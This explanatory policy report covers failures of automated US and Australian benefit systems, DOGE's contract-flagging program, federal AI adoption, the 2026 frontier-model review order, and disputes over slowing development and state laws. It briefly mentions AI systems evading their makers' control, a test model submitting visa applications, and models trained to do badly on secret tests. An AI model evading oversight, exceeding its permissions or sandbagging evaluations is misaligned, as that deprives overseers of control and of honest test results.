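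In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a system that cost about $47 million, to detect claimants who had lied about their earnings. If an employer reported someone's wages for a three-month period, the software could spread them evenly over every week. A person who worked in April and claimed benefits in June could then appear to have hidden income. MiDAS sent questions to claimants' online accounts, which many people no longer checked, and counted a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed sum, plus interest, and the state seized wages and tax refunds to collect it.

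The agency stopped making fully automated findings in August 2015, after 22 months and after claimants had sued. A later state review found that 85% of about 40,000 fully automated accusations were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,600 cases, and 44% of those were also wrong, bringing the total to about 44,000 false accusations. The state refunded about $21 million and later agreed to a $20 million settlement.

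Australia's Robodebt scheme used a similar calculation on a much larger scale. From 2015 the government compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual tax records, and in 2016 it automated most of the process. The software divided a year's income by 26 to estimate what someone had earned each fortnight. If a person earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, the software would calculate an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when the person had correctly reported earning nothing. The person then had to disprove the resulting debt.

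The Australian government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. It had to repay that money and cancel the remaining debts. It also paid A$112 million in compensation and agreed in 2025 to pay A$475 million more.

Government lawyers advised in 2014, before Robodebt began, that averaging income this way might be unlawful. By early 2017 newspapers were reporting false debts, but the government kept relying on averages alone until November 2019. The earlier calculation of whether to test a system counted the months until someone notices the harm. Judging by Robodebt, an agency should instead count the months until someone with authority stops the system, which may be years longer.

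The Australian and Michigan systems followed rules that people had written and did not learn from data. Neither would count as AI under OMB's definition, so a federal agency could run something similar today without applying the minimum practices. The worst faults were the policy decisions to treat an average as proof and to make claimants prove their innocence. Automation let Australia go from about 20,000 checks a year to as many as 20,000 a week, with far fewer staff looking at each case. The 44% error rate in Michigan's partly human cases suggests that adding a reviewer has limited value when the reviewer has to apply the same bad rule.

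In 2025, a language model caused some of the errors in a federal review of contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. DOGE wanted to cut contracts there, and one of its engineers, Sahil Lavingia, wrote a program that used an OpenAI model to identify those that were "munchable", meaning unnecessary. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that the program had flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each document. The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands of dollars. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research.

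The invented values were the model's error. Lavingia chose how much text it received, and he asked it to judge which services the department could do without but told it very little about how the department worked. A presidential order created the hurry by giving agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Lavingia told ProPublica that nobody should simply act on his program's output, and the department said its staff had reviewed the contracts before cancelling any, so it is unclear how many cancellations the program caused or how much they harmed veterans.

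Within about three months, ProPublica exposed the program DOGE used to choose contracts to cancel. That was much sooner than Michigan or Australia stopped their systems, but it was possible only because ProPublica had obtained the code. The official safeguards might never have revealed the problem, because DOGE's tools do not appear in the inventories and choosing contracts to cancel is not on Vought's list of uses presumed to be high-impact.

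### What has held agencies back

The safeguards for AI were probably not the main obstacle to adoption, because there is no sign that adoption sped up sharply after the second Trump administration loosened them. Agencies reported 1,423 more uses in 2024 than in 2023, and 1,478 more in 2025 than in 2024. These figures are rough, because the number of agencies reporting nearly doubled in 2024 and NASA inflated the increase in 2025. A year may also be too short for looser rules to have their full effect.

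Officials at 10 of the 12 agencies that GAO questioned said existing federal policy could get in the way of generative AI. The policies GAO described were mainly about privacy, cybersecurity and purchasing, and M-25-21 could not remove most of them. Three agencies blamed delays on waiting for FedRAMP's security approval. Eight agencies had trouble getting the technical resources they needed, seven reported problems with funding, and six had trouble finding or training staff. These counts are a weak guide to how much each problem slowed agencies down.

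Brookings gives more weight to staff, budgets and culture. Its analyst interviewed 11 current and former employees of eight agencies and collected federal job advertisements from 2016 onwards. Just under 3% of more than 56,000 technical job listings mentioned AI. The number mentioning AI reached 318 in 2024, during Biden's hiring drive. From the start of 2025 to March 2026, agencies advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of job.

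Recent hires were also easy to lose in the 2025 staff cuts, because employees on probation have less protection against dismissal. The Internal Revenue Service had 126 active uses of AI in summer 2025 but had lost 63 employees who worked on AI, according to GAO figures in FedTech's *The AI Use That's Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026). Losing such employees slows adoption and can make the remaining rules more burdensome, since agencies need specialists to test systems and complete security reviews.

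The budget process also delays adoption, and no AI memorandum can fix that. Agencies begin planning a budget about a year and a half before the fiscal year starts. An official preparing the 2027 budget in spring 2025 had to guess what AI would be able to do, and what it would cost, from October 2026. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for projects outside this cycle, has supported more than 60 projects at 34 agencies, with $51 million for AI-related work. But applicants have to submit detailed plans and usually repay the money, and the fund lost its authority to make new awards for two months before Congress renewed it.

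Agencies seem to need outside help most when they try to move beyond a pilot. Contractors worked on 72% of the AI uses that agencies had deployed, compared with about half of those not yet deployed. Agencies may have recently become better at building their own tools. Or they may be able to build a prototype but lack the staff to turn it into a working service, in which case purchasing rules and money matter more at that stage than AI safeguards do.

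Culture is harder to separate from rules, because officials may be cautious for fear of breaking them. The administration gave them another reason for caution by linking AI to DOGE's job cuts. Brookings suggests that staff may hesitate to adopt time-saving tools if they expect to lose their jobs as a result. In Pennsylvania, participants mentioned old habits and a lack of time to learn. Some British staff held back because they did not know what the rules allowed. One Copilot user, worried about sensitive information, admitted to being "more hesitant to use it than I should have been". A clearer rule would probably have helped that person more than removing the rules altogether.

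The evidence that public distrust slows adoption is weaker. Only 17% of Americans expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next two decades, according to Pew figures cited by Brookings. Distrust could well matter for a system that decides benefit claims, since people may complain about it or refuse to use it. But it does not explain why so many internal tools are still pilots, because most of the public never sees them.

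## Federal review of frontier models and the dispute over state laws

Trump's policy towards the companies that build frontier models changed course more than his policy on agencies' own use of AI. In January 2025 he freed developers from federal reporting duties. In June 2026 he asked them to let the government examine their strongest models before release, but refused to make this compulsory. He also tried to stop states from setting their own rules.

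### Reporting duties and the AI Safety Institute

In EO 14110, Biden required developers to report to the Commerce Department under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defence. This applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Developers had to report planned training runs, how they protected the model's weights, and what happened when testers tried to make the model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and capacity.

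A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply because a company can work out how much it will use before training starts. But the threshold measures the computing power used to train a model, not what the model can do, so it becomes a worse guide as developers learn to get more from the same amount. Biden's order also did not give the Commerce Department power to stop a release. The department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalised it when Trump revoked the order.

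Testing was a separate, voluntary arrangement. In November 2023 the Biden administration announced a new AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the institute access to major new models before and after release.

The revocation ended the reporting duties but not the institute, which worked by agreement with companies. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He wanted it to be industry's main contact in government and to focus on national security risks, such as hacking and biological weapons, and on weaknesses in foreign models. Its purpose changed less than the removal of "safety" from its name suggests, because it kept testing American models by agreement.

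It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the administration uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026).

### The order of 2 June 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model helped change the administration's mind. According to SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing*, Anthropic gave a limited group access to the model in April 2026, and the model could find critical flaws in software. Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release publicly, Cameron wrote in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). Models that find flaws help whoever gets them first, so the government wanted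 defenders to have them before attackers did.

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had been ready to sign a nearly identical order in late May but abruptly postponed it. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14. SOFX attributes the delay to a concern that 90 days would disadvantage American companies against Chinese ones. In the order he signed, Trump settled on 30 days.

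He signed the final version, EO 14409, on 2 June. The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and the review it describes works like this:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
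2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the date when it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
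5. The developer releases the model to everyone else when it likes.

The government's 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, who receive it before the public does, though press accounts often describe the period as a wait before public release. A company that gave the government 30 days and its partners another 60 would delay public release by three months. A company that declined to take part would not have to wait.

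The tests cover only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at finding software flaws would fall below the threshold. CAISI can still test for biological risks under its own agreements, but Trump did not include those tests in this review.

It is also not entirely clear who does the testing. Trump assigned the design of the framework to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks. He told them only to consult the Commerce Department, an instruction that was not in the May draft, according to BGR. Yet by October the Commerce Department was managing the reviews and had completed or begun them for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as Curi reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026). It is likely that intelligence officials decide which models qualify and civilian staff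 deal with the companies, but the government has not publicly explained how the work is divided.

Neither group can block a release. Trump specified that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Greenberg Traurig and others describe this as a prohibition on licensing, which is a slight overstatement because Trump did not rule out licensing under another law.

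| | Biden's reporting duties (2023) | AI Safety Institute agreements (2024) | Trump's framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | More than 10^26 operations in training | Major new models from companies that signed | Models above a classified threshold for hacking ability |
| Compulsory? | Yes | No | No |
| What the government gets | Information, including test results | Access to the model | Access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it |
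| Power to block release | None | None | None |

Trump's framework can give officials better information than Biden's reporting duties did, because officials can examine the model instead of reading the company's account of it. But a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

Because the review can't block models, it prevents harm only if someone acts on its findings. In the earlier calculation of whether to test first, q was the chance that a test catches a harmful system. Here q must also include the chance that the company responds. If testers spot 70% of dangerous models and companies fix or hold back half of those, q falls to 35%.

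The review is also useful regardless of how the company responds. If testers learn that a model can break into a widely used program, the government can get the program fixed before the model is public. Trump ordered a clearinghouse to find such flaws, check them and coordinate the repairs. He also wanted agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. This part of the order promotes adoption too, since it aims to get the strongest models to defenders quickly.

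The reviews may also be less voluntary than they appear. Most frontier developers sell to the government, and they had seen the Defense Department cut off Anthropic three months earlier over its contract terms. A company might reasonably fear losing federal business if it refused a review, even if no official said so.

### A framework that outsiders could not read

Officials had 60 days to design the framework, until 1 August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry partners would come to discuss it the next day, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden...* (2026).

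There is good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, because developers who knew the exact tasks could train a model to do badly on them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worried the government. But officials could publish the rules for taking part, including how a company applies, who sees its model, how they protect its trade secrets and what happens after a worrying result, without revealing the test questions. While those rules stay secret, a small developer that was not at the August meeting has trouble preparing for a review, and outside experts can't judge whether 30 days is enough.

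### The call for a slowdown

In September 2026 the argument moved from testing finished models to how fast companies build new ones. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had publicly supported slowing AI development, even though their companies were competing to build the strongest model. They did so amid reports of AI systems evading their makers' control.

Trump refused, though on 13 September he accepted that some regulation was needed, without giving specifics. He said he didn't want to give up the American lead over China, and he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" that he did not identify, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

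People who favour a slowdown argue that developers are building new models faster than anyone can learn to control them, and that some of the possible damage would be permanent. Extra months would let safety researchers catch up only if they learned something useful in that time, as in Gan's model of pauses.

Trump's objection is that China would not wait, and its strength depends on the length of the pause. Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, so American companies could probably keep most of their lead through a pause of a month, but not of a year. Chinese developers also learn from American models once those are public, so a slower American schedule might slow them a little too. Nobody knows by how much, and a president who misjudged this could not easily win the lead back.

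Some officials worry instead that established companies could use a slowdown to protect themselves. According to Curi, David Sacks, a prominent figure in Trump's AI policy, and Emil Michael at the Pentagon are wary that a slowdown or new regulation would reduce competition among frontier companies. A pause on models above a certain capability would benefit a company that already had such a model. That is a reason to examine who benefits from a particular proposal, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented, because a company can be right about a risk and still benefit from measures to reduce it.

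### Why companies do not simply slow down

An invented example illustrates the usual answer to why companies that want to go slower would need the government. Two companies each decide whether to pause for six months. Each pause makes the world safer, which is worth $3 billion to each company. A company that pauses alone loses $10 billion in business, while its rival gains $8 billion. If both pause, each loses $2 billion because customers postpone some purchases.

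| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | +4 | −7 |
| Company continues | +11 | 0 |

Each company earns more by continuing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore continue and end up with 0, although both would prefer the 4 they would get by pausing together. So a chief executive can sincerely ask the government to slow everyone down while refusing to slow down alone.

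A binding agreement would solve the problem for these two companies, but a third company outside it could remove the benefit. If customers moved to a Chinese developer during the pause and each American company lost more than 6 instead of 2, both would be better off without the agreement. This is a commercial version of Trump's argument about China. It is most persuasive for a long pause and for products that customers can easily replace.

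American companies also face an obstacle in antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. An agreement to delay new models could well count as a violation. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had made such an agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

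The subscribers have a weak case if they rely only on public statements. Executives who say similar things have not necessarily agreed on anything, and the courts protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. A private deal on the pace of development would be much riskier for the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that an engineers' association could not justify its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition was dangerous because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings.

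Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one. Both have a point. Companies can already share testing methods or warn one another about a security flaw with fairly little legal risk, but discussing prices or release dates is riskier, and a slowdown would require them to discuss release dates. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

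A statute could deal with both the coordination problem and the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other. Trump declined to seek one, which left the companies to choose between slowing down alone and making an agreement that might be illegal.

### The accord and the task force

On 29 September Trump and a group of AI company leaders signed an accord that provides for internal and external reviews of the technology, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump has called the accord "morally binding". His administration has not explained how it will check whether the companies comply.

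Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, and other officials think the accord has more force than that. They argue that outside audits and direct reports to corporate boards have serious consequences under securities law, Curi reports. Shareholders could sue a company that told investors it was following the accord when it wasn't. This gives a company with many investors a real incentive, but securities law protects people who lose money on the shares, so a hospital that lost its records to an AI-assisted attack could not sue under it.

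Trump then named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force: Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Kupor; Michael; and Andrew Ferguson, whom he had made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. The task force has no statutory authority, as Stan noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Trump wanted it to consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

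The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The leaders commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three risk areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with military uses, and the control of AI models. They discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

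Michael is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about hacks, breaches and similar incidents. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate correction. Without a statute they can't fine anyone, so they would probably rely on publicity and federal contracts to put pressure on companies. The reporting duties Biden had imposed covered training and test results more than accidents, but they were legally binding.

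The administration is divided over how much to oversee AI companies. Curi writes that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews. Michael, who is in charge of collecting warnings, is more sceptical of oversight and among those most worried about slowing companies down.

Kupor argues that fixed legislation could become outdated almost immediately and have unintended effects. Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations illustrates the first problem, because the capability of a model trained with that much computing power keeps changing. But Congress could require a review and let an agency revise the threshold, much as Trump let the NSA's director decide which models his framework covers. Kupor's argument, though good against rigid rules, is therefore much weaker against a compulsory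 but flexible review.

### Who the testers answer to

CAISSI is very small for testing the world's most capable models. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has been filling in. The centre has stopped publishing its findings, and in August Congress began asking why. These details come from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November.

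Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the reporter that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. An earlier account partly supports theirs. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. According to that report, Lutnick had six months earlier invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre.

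Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Supporters of the move reply that CAISSI's staff may get more attention if they are close to the president, and perhaps more money, which the centre badly needs. OpenAI, whose models CAISSI tests, has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and backing.

Both effects are possible at once, and so far there is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result. Critics have good reason to worry about the end of publication, because outsiders can no longer compare what testers found with what a company says about its own model. By contrast, federal researchers publish the results of crash tests on new cars, so buyers don't have to trust either the manufacturer or the White House. CAISI could publish at least a summary for each model, wherever its staff work, and leave out details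 that would help an attacker.

### The moratorium that Congress rejected

Federal law places few binding requirements on frontier models, so some states have passed their own. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It defines a frontier model using the same threshold as Biden had, 10^26 operations. Colorado passed a law in 2024 on discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. The two laws raise separate questions because California's concerns how companies build models and Colorado's concerns how other businesses use them.

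The Trump administration and its allies in Congress see state AI laws as a barrier to deployment. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of these laws as part of a tax and spending bill. The Senate turned the ban into a condition for federal broadband money, then removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Several Republican governors had opposed it.

Republican leaders tried again that November, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). They considered adding the ban to the annual defence bill, but the final version left it out. Trump signed EO 14365, the order on state AI laws, on 11 December 2025.

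### What EO 14365 can do

Trump can't cancel a state law by order, so he used four indirect methods. Each has a legal limit.

President Trump told the Justice Department to create a task force within 30 days to sue states over their AI laws. The department could argue that the laws unduly burden commerce between states, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to use in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs. The argument is also hard to make against a California law on frontier models, which does not favour local companies, since many of the largest developers are based there. The government probably has a better chance under the First Amendment against laws that force companies to make statements, because courts have struck down some requirements of that kind.

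Trump also tried to use federal funding to discourage state AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days and to deny states with such laws certain leftover broadband funds, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions for their grants. But Congress controls federal spending. Grant conditions must be clear to states when they accept the money, and they should relate to the grant's purpose. A state could argue that a law on AI in hiring has nothing to do with rural broadband.

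The remaining two methods rely on federal regulators. Trump wanted the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive conduct overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers. An agency can override state law only within the powers Congress has given it. The FCC regulates services such as telephone and broadcasting, and its authority over AI models is doubtful. An FTC policy statement would explain the agency's interpretation of the law but would not bind courts.

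The Electronic Privacy Information Center has opposed every federal attempt to override state laws since the order. In late November 2026 it was still arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). The center is clearly right about the president's own power, but its claim about agencies is too broad, because a valid federal regulation can override a state law if Congress has authorised it.

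The order may still have an effect even if the administration does not win in court. A governor who is unsure of keeping broadband money may veto a bill, and a small state may not want to pay for a lawsuit. Trump can therefore discourage new laws more easily than remove existing ones.

### One national rule or many state ones

Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues for a single national rule in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026). He argues that experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing, and that a federal framework will help only if it replaces them. The case is strongest for frontier models, because a developer releases one model to the whole country and can't easily build a separate version for each state. The strictest large state may therefore end up setting the rule for everyone, including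 people in other states who can't vote for its legislators.

Complying with many state laws also takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose that complying with each state's law costs $200,000 and 20 states have one. The total of $4 million is 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $1 billion, but 40% for one that earns $10 million. This assumes that each law requires separate work. If 20 states require nearly the same safety plan, a company can write one plan and post it for each state. The burden depends on how much the laws conflict, which can't be measured by counting them.

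Defenders of state laws answer that nobody yet knows which rules work. If Colorado requires tests for discrimination and Utah doesn't, researchers can compare what happens to job applicants and businesses in each. A mistake in one state's law also harms fewer people than a mistake in a national law, and other states can avoid repeating it. The same reasoning favours pilots over immediate rollout in a federal agency.

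State experiments work much better for regulating the use of AI than for regulating frontier models. Hiring software affects people who apply for jobs in the state where it is used, so that state sees both the benefits and the drawbacks. If a model helps someone to attack a power grid, the victims may live anywhere, and comparing states would reveal very little. Congress could sensibly set one rule for building frontier models and leave hiring, insurance and schools largely to the states. Trump went some way towards this in EO 14365 by asking his advisers for a proposed law that would leave in place state rules on child safety and on states' own use of AI. But he also criticised Colorado's law, which regulates how AI is used rather than how frontier models are built.

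The effect of overriding state laws also depends on what would replace them. The 2025 moratorium would have put nothing in their place. The law firm Lathrop GPM, in *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*, treats the June 2026 order on frontier models as building on the December order, but the federal review in the June order is voluntary. If Congress overrode California's law and relied on that review, developers would lose a binding duty to report serious incidents.

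There is also a tension in the administration's position. Kupor opposes a federal AI safety statute because it might soon be out of date, but a statute barring states from acting would be just as fixed, and Congress might take as long to correct it.

### Bills in Congress

Trump presented a national legislative framework in March 2026. Its topics included children, free speech, creators and the workforce, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Members of Congress have since proposed several versions of their own.

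In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years and write some existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The time limit answers part of the objection to a moratorium, because states could act again if Congress did nothing further, but three years is a long time in this field. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

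Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft would make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Companies would get the single national rule they want, and advocates of restraint would get what they want too, the power to block models, which both Biden's and Trump's orders lacked. Mistakes would also do more harm. An official who could block a model might hold back a useful one for fear of blame, as Pahlka's cautious reviewers do, or use the power against a company that had criticised the president.

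Pressure on Congress to act grew during the slowdown dispute. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the September recess until members passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. McDaniel found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) that more lawmakers were willing to regulate AI development but that passing a law might still take a long time.

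Congress had not passed a federal standard by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' gains in the November midterms, but thinks the next Congress could produce one, along with tougher oversight. The new Congress convenes in January 2027, about five weeks before the task force's deadline.
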